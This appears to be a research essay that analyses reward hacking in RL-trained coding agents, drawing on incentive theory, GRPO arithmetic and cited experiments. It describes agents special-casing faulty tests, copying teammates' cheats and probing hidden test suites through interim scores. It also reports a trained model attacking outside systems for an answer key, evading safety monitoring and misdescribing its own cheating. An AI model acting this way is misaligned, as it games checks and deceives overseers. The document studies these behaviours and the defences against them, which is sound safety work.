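The effect on effort can also be negative. In *Feedback and Motivation in Dynamic Tournaments* (Ederer, 2010), two workers compete for one prize, and the employer sees halfway through who is ahead. Each worker adds effort until the marginal cost of effort equals its effect on the chance of winning. Suppose a unit of effort adds 0.4 to that chance when the contest is close and 0.1 when one worker is far ahead, and the two situations are equally likely. Workers who don't know which situation they are in act on the average, 0.25.

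| Marginal cost of effort $e$ | Effort without feedback | Average effort with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{e}$ | 0.063 | 0.085 |
| $e$ | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| $e^2$ | 0.500 | 0.474 |

Feedback raises effort if marginal cost flattens out as effort increases, and lowers it if marginal cost climbs ever more steeply.

Ederer then assumes that effort achieves more for able workers. Feedback now tells workers something about their own ability, so those who are doing well try harder and those who are doing badly ease off. This raises total output, because more of the effort comes from the workers who use it best. Workers also try harder before the evaluation, hoping to convince their rival that they are more able. But knowing that one of them has a large lead discourages both workers. Ederer mentions work by Goltsman and Mukherjee in which an employer does best by revealing only part of the interim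 result.

GRPO also creates competition between attempts, because each attempt's credit depends on the others' scores. But the attempts normally run separately, and the agent can't see the others' progress during an attempt, so it can't reduce its effort because it is behind.

Feedback may have no effect if the reward is a reputation. In the career-concerns model with normal distributions, another unit of output improves the manager's opinion by the same amount whether the worker is doing well or badly. Interim scores matter more when the reward rises in steps, and an agent can then use them to see exactly when manipulation would increase its reward.

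Suppose the company releases any agent that scores at least 70 out of 100, interim scores are spread evenly over the scale, and cosmetic changes can add 3 points. Release gives an agent a reward of 1, and making the changes subtracts 0.1. Without feedback, an agent doesn't know its interim score, and the changes have a 3% chance of deciding whether it is released. They add only 0.03 to its expected reward, so no agent makes them. With feedback, the 3% of agents between 67 and 70 make the changes and pass undeservedly. If the changes subtract only 0.02, every agent makes them without feedback, and only that same 3% do with it. The company can correct for changes that every agent makes by raising the standard to 73, but when only some agents make them, it can't tell which ones did. Feedback can therefore reduce manipulation and still leave the company worse informed.

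*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) describes an earlier study of coding agents in which the only pressure that raised cheating was telling the agent that its previous three attempts had failed and that the team lead had criticised them. Failures during a run seem to matter less. *Truthgate* (2026) compares 55 runs in which a coding agent cheated on a faulty test with 305 in which it did not. When one run is picked at random from each group, the cheating run has the longer streak of failed tests about 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Sixteen of the 55 cheating agents wrote a special case for the test into their first version of the program, before running any test, because they had read in the test file what the grader would accept. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that knowing the test mattered more than frustration with the score.

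### Keeping the weights secret

*Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) shows that an employer can sometimes reduce gaming by hiding how much each task counts. In the paper's model, a worker has two tasks, and only the worker knows which is easier.

Suppose a contractor has eight hours to divide between repairs and documentation. An hour earns 1 point on the easier task and 0.8 on the other. If both kinds of points count equally, the contractor spends all eight hours on the easier task. The company instead announces that it will toss a coin after the work is finished and pay for only one task. A contractor with utility $\sqrt{x}$ from $x$ points then chooses $h$, the hours on the easier task, to maximise

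$$\tfrac12\sqrt{h} + \tfrac12\sqrt{0.8\,(8-h)}.$$

The best choice is 4.44 hours on the easier task and 3.56 on the other. The company gets a nearly even split without knowing which task is easier, though it must compensate the contractor for the risk.

This depends on risk aversion. A contractor who is indifferent to risk values an hour on the easier task at 0.5 and an hour on the other at 0.4, so they spend all eight hours on the easier task, as they would without the coin.

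The basic policy-gradient update is also indifferent to risk, and it trains the agent to be indifferent too. Repetition makes the uncertainty matter even less. If the company tosses a coin for each of 512 attempts, the share of attempts scored on repairs will usually be within about two percentage points of one half, so the batch rewards something close to a fixed, equal weighting. Keeping a fixed weighting secret doesn't prevent the agent from adapting to it either, because the update reinforces whatever earned more, even if the agent never works out the weights.

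GRPO gives a different result. Suppose one coin toss applies to a whole group of attempts, and scores are proportional to hours. When the easier task counts, attempts with more time on it get positive credit. When the other task counts, the same attempts get equally large negative credit, because GRPO divides by the spread of the group's scores, which removes the difference between 1 and 0.8. The two cases cancel on average, so the policy keeps its initial division of time.

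A designer can get the balanced split more directly by rewarding $\sqrt{x_1} + \sqrt{x_2}$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the points on the two tasks. An agent that maximises this sum chooses 4.44 and 3.56 hours, without a coin toss or any secrecy about the scoring. The square roots have the same effect as the contractor's aversion to risk, so a designer who can use this reward doesn't need a risk-averse agent.

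It is an open question whether keeping the weights secret would lead an agent that has finished training, and that reasons about its grader, to balance its effort. Like the contractor, such an agent faces one run with unknown weights, but its training does not guarantee that it will respond cautiously.

Hiding a test's contents differs from hiding its weight because an agent that doesn't know which invoice the test uses can't write a special case for it, whatever its attitude to risk.

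### Agents that act on beliefs about their grader

An agent can also form beliefs about grading during training and keep them afterwards. Højmark and colleagues, who ran the promise-breaking experiment with o3, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that such beliefs change its behaviour.

To measure this, they had to change two beliefs at once. When they taught a model only that one authority preferred a certain coding style, the model sometimes concluded that others must want it too. In one case, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a style that invented documents attributed to EU law, reasoning that the leadership would endorse the law. Højmark and colleagues therefore set the grader against another authority, trained a second copy of the model on the reverse, and measured

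$$R(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{other wants not-}f) - R(\text{grader wants not-}f,\ \text{other wants } f),$$

where $R$ is how often the model's code has feature $f$. Most of their features were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks, so that neither choice made the program better.

They applied this to four checkpoints from one o3 training run, retrained 36 copies of each, and tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the preference for the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law grew during training, while preferences among the other three changed much less. But the evidence that the preference for the grader grew was mixed on ordinary agentic coding tasks.

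The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks where cheating earned reward. When the models chose between two ways of writing a list, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned the cheats these models had learned, so training on flawed tasks seems to have made them more attentive to graders in general.

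The method has several limits. The trend over training comes from a single run, most of the tasks were short, and retraining a model on documents could change more than the intended belief. A model may also remember a planted belief when asked directly but fail to use it in a complicated task, so a small gap doesn't prove that the model ignores its grader. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be easier, but a capable model may recognise that as a test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, note that models' awareness of being evaluated has already affected alignment test results.

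### A model trained on flawed tasks

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic ran large-scale training of a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 real training environments in which they knew cheating could earn reward. They wanted to approximate what might happen if a developer made little effort to prevent reward hacking.

The model learned to cheat in training and then did much worse things in simulations of recent security incidents. It attacked systems outside the exercise to get an answer key, even after describing those systems as real, and it tried to get around safety monitoring. The checkpoint it was trained from never made unauthorised attacks. The trained model's written reasoning focused strongly on satisfying the grader or getting a high score.

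In evaluations with no clear grader and no high-scoring way to misbehave, the same model appeared aligned. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or pursue reward beyond the current task. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the model refused ordinary requests for help with a terrorist plot but could be made to comply if the prompt said its answer would be graded and a grader was clearly visible. Its behaviour therefore depended heavily on cues about scoring, so a test that does not resemble a graded task could miss the problem.

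Qi and colleagues conclude only tentatively that reward hacking in training contributed to the real incidents. They chose environments for their flaws, so the results show what frequent cheating in training can lead to, not what a typical training run produces. Comparing the model with its starting point also can't separate the effect of the flawed tasks from the effect of further reinforcement learning. Training another copy for the same length of time on repaired versions of the same environments would separate the two effects.

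### One sentence about what counts as accepted

Information about grading can change behaviour without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with a visible test whose expected answer was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade special-casing and invited the agent to stop and explain if the task was impossible.

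Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 33% of agents (133 of 408) cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions that said the system accepts code that passes the visible tests.

| Condition | Sentence about acceptance | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|---|
| alone | yes | 30 of 68 (44%) |
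| team, empty record | no | 4 of 68 (6%) |

This comparison changes both the sentence and the team, but the sentence is the likely cause because the lone agents who never saw it cheated about as rarely as the team without it. The sentence told the agents only which check would be decisive. It did not permit cheating, which the instructions still prohibited.

Agents also learned from one another's scores. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied a teammate's cheat when the record marked it as accepted. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered this to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats. The rejected submissions still showed how to pass the test, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated.

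The timing of warnings from honest teammates mattered. After a warning that named the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't show whether the cheat had passed, compared with 82% when it showed that the cheat had passed.

About four-fifths of the agents were copies of one model, gpt-5.6-luna, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. In most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The effect isn't universal, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid changed no model's weights, so the results cover how trained agents use information about grading but not what they would learn from it during training.

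### How far measured rates agree

Two comparisons from late 2026 tested some of the same models. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) placed nine agents in situations where honest work was difficult and a clue pointed to a shortcut, such as another candidate's answer. Trying to use the shortcut counted as cheating. The tenth part of the score, on flattery, measured how far an agent shifted its estimates towards the user's opinion. The security company Gray Swan published the other comparison on 1 December, according to Albeu's *Modelet e OpenAI dhe Anthropic manipulohen më rrallë*. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says it measures how often models exploit gaps in an evaluation system across 25 scenarios.

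| Model | CheatBench | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 50.9% |

Both show Claude Opus 5.5 far below the other two, but they differ on the order of those two and on all three levels. Gray Swan's lowest rate was 0.8%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. With only 25 scenarios, a rate that low must come from repeated runs of the same scenarios, so it is better evidence about those 25 situations than about new ones.

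Small changes in wording can considerably change how often agents cheat. In one CheatBench chess task, cheating fell sharply when Phan and colleagues asked agents to show their chess ability against other players instead of asking them to beat the best chess algorithms. Reminders against cheating often reduced it but didn't reliably prevent it, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored higher when told to submit its own work. Agents that said they suspected a test of their honesty cheated no less than the others.

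Asking an agent afterwards whether it cheated is a poor substitute for checking what it did. The Decoder reports in *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* that the UK's AI Security Institute found that five models cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs on cybersecurity tasks. When questioned, the models described their behaviour as wrong less than half the time.

### Hidden tests and what they leak

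Vaid recommends that a system accept a submission only after it has passed hidden tests. Code that special-cases a visible test then earns no reward, and no teammate sees it marked as accepted. But hidden tests don't help where they have the same gaps as the visible ones.

Hidden tests may add little to the detection of cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared them with a language-model judge on programming problems. The judge was very effective in clear cases, and hidden tests brought only a minimal improvement. Hidden tests revealed much more in SpecBench, though some of what they revealed may be honest failure. SpecBench's programs are much larger, and a special case is harder to spot in thousands of lines than in a short solution.

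Frequent interim scores can gradually reveal hidden tests. If the invoicing agent sees only a pass or fail at the end, it learns at most one bit about the tests, which is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If it sees the share of 50 tests passed after each of 40 turns, it can learn up to about 227 bits, so it can check guesses about the tests one by one. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden test suite.

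The designer can limit this leak without weakening the training signal by recording every score for the update but showing the agent few or none of them. The agent then loses feedback that would help it correct honest mistakes. As a compromise, the designer can let the agent run the visible tests without limit and use the hidden results only for the update. Some information still reaches the agent if the same bug recurs often in training, because a guess that happens to match a hidden test earns more reward.

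### Rotating criteria and random audits

Rotating the criteria is like the coin toss between tasks, in that a learner without risk aversion responds to the average over rounds. Rotation reduces the amount of evaluation needed, and the noise it adds, as with rubric dropout, may slow the learning of tricks that satisfy a single criterion. It doesn't help against an answer that satisfies every criterion in the pool without being good.

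Audits catch gaming that the regular score misses, but random ones often find nothing. Suppose that in each batch of 512 runs, 1% (about five) contain a cheat, and the company inspects a random 5% (about 26). It will find no cheats in about 77% of batches. It can do better by choosing which runs to inspect. If 30 runs pass the visible tests but do badly on the hidden ones, and these include all the cheats, inspecting 26 of them will find about four cheats. Some inspections should stay random, because a policy can learn cheats that the selection rule misses.

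The designer must also decide whether audit results affect the reward. If they do, the policy may stop cheating only where it expects an audit. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against bad behaviour can change a reward-seeking model's beliefs about what earns reward without making it care more about what the developer wants. Keeping some audits out of training gives the designer a measurement that the policy has had no chance to adapt to.

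### Repairing the task

None of these remedies works if the task rewards only cheating. When a faulty test rejects every correct program, honest attempts get zero and any cheat gets full reward. If each of eight attempts has a 7% chance of being a cheat, the rate for Vaid's lone agents, 44% of groups will contain at least one cheat, and GRPO will then give all the positive credit to cheating. If the chance per attempt is 44%, the rate that followed the sentence about acceptance, this happens in 99% of groups. Hiding the faulty test would only make it harder for an honest agent to notice and report the fault.

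The basic way to check a test is to run a known correct solution and see whether it passes. This finds tests that reject good work. To find tests that accept bad work, the designer also needs plausible wrong solutions. Tasks without a known solution are harder to check, and a capable agent may have the most to learn from them.

Anthropic says in its alignment assessment of the cybersecurity incidents that it has renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that encourage misbehaviour. It has also added a pre-release test with a security task that has no solution within the rules. However, Qi and colleagues expect reward hacking to become harder to eliminate as models improve, and they recommend methods that limit the damage from any that remains.

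A designer can also reward an agent for reporting a broken task, so that an honest agent still earns something when success is impossible. The size of this reward matters if nobody checks the reports. Suppose a working repair earns 1 and a report earns 0.3. An agent with a 20% chance of repairing a difficult bug would then do better to call the task broken, while an agent that can cheat for a full reward would still prefer to cheat. If the designer checks the reports, they can solve the first problem by rewarding only reports of real faults. They can also reward those reports as much as repairs, so that the agent has no reason to prefer cheating to reporting. But the designer then has to find out, for every report, whether the task was really broken.
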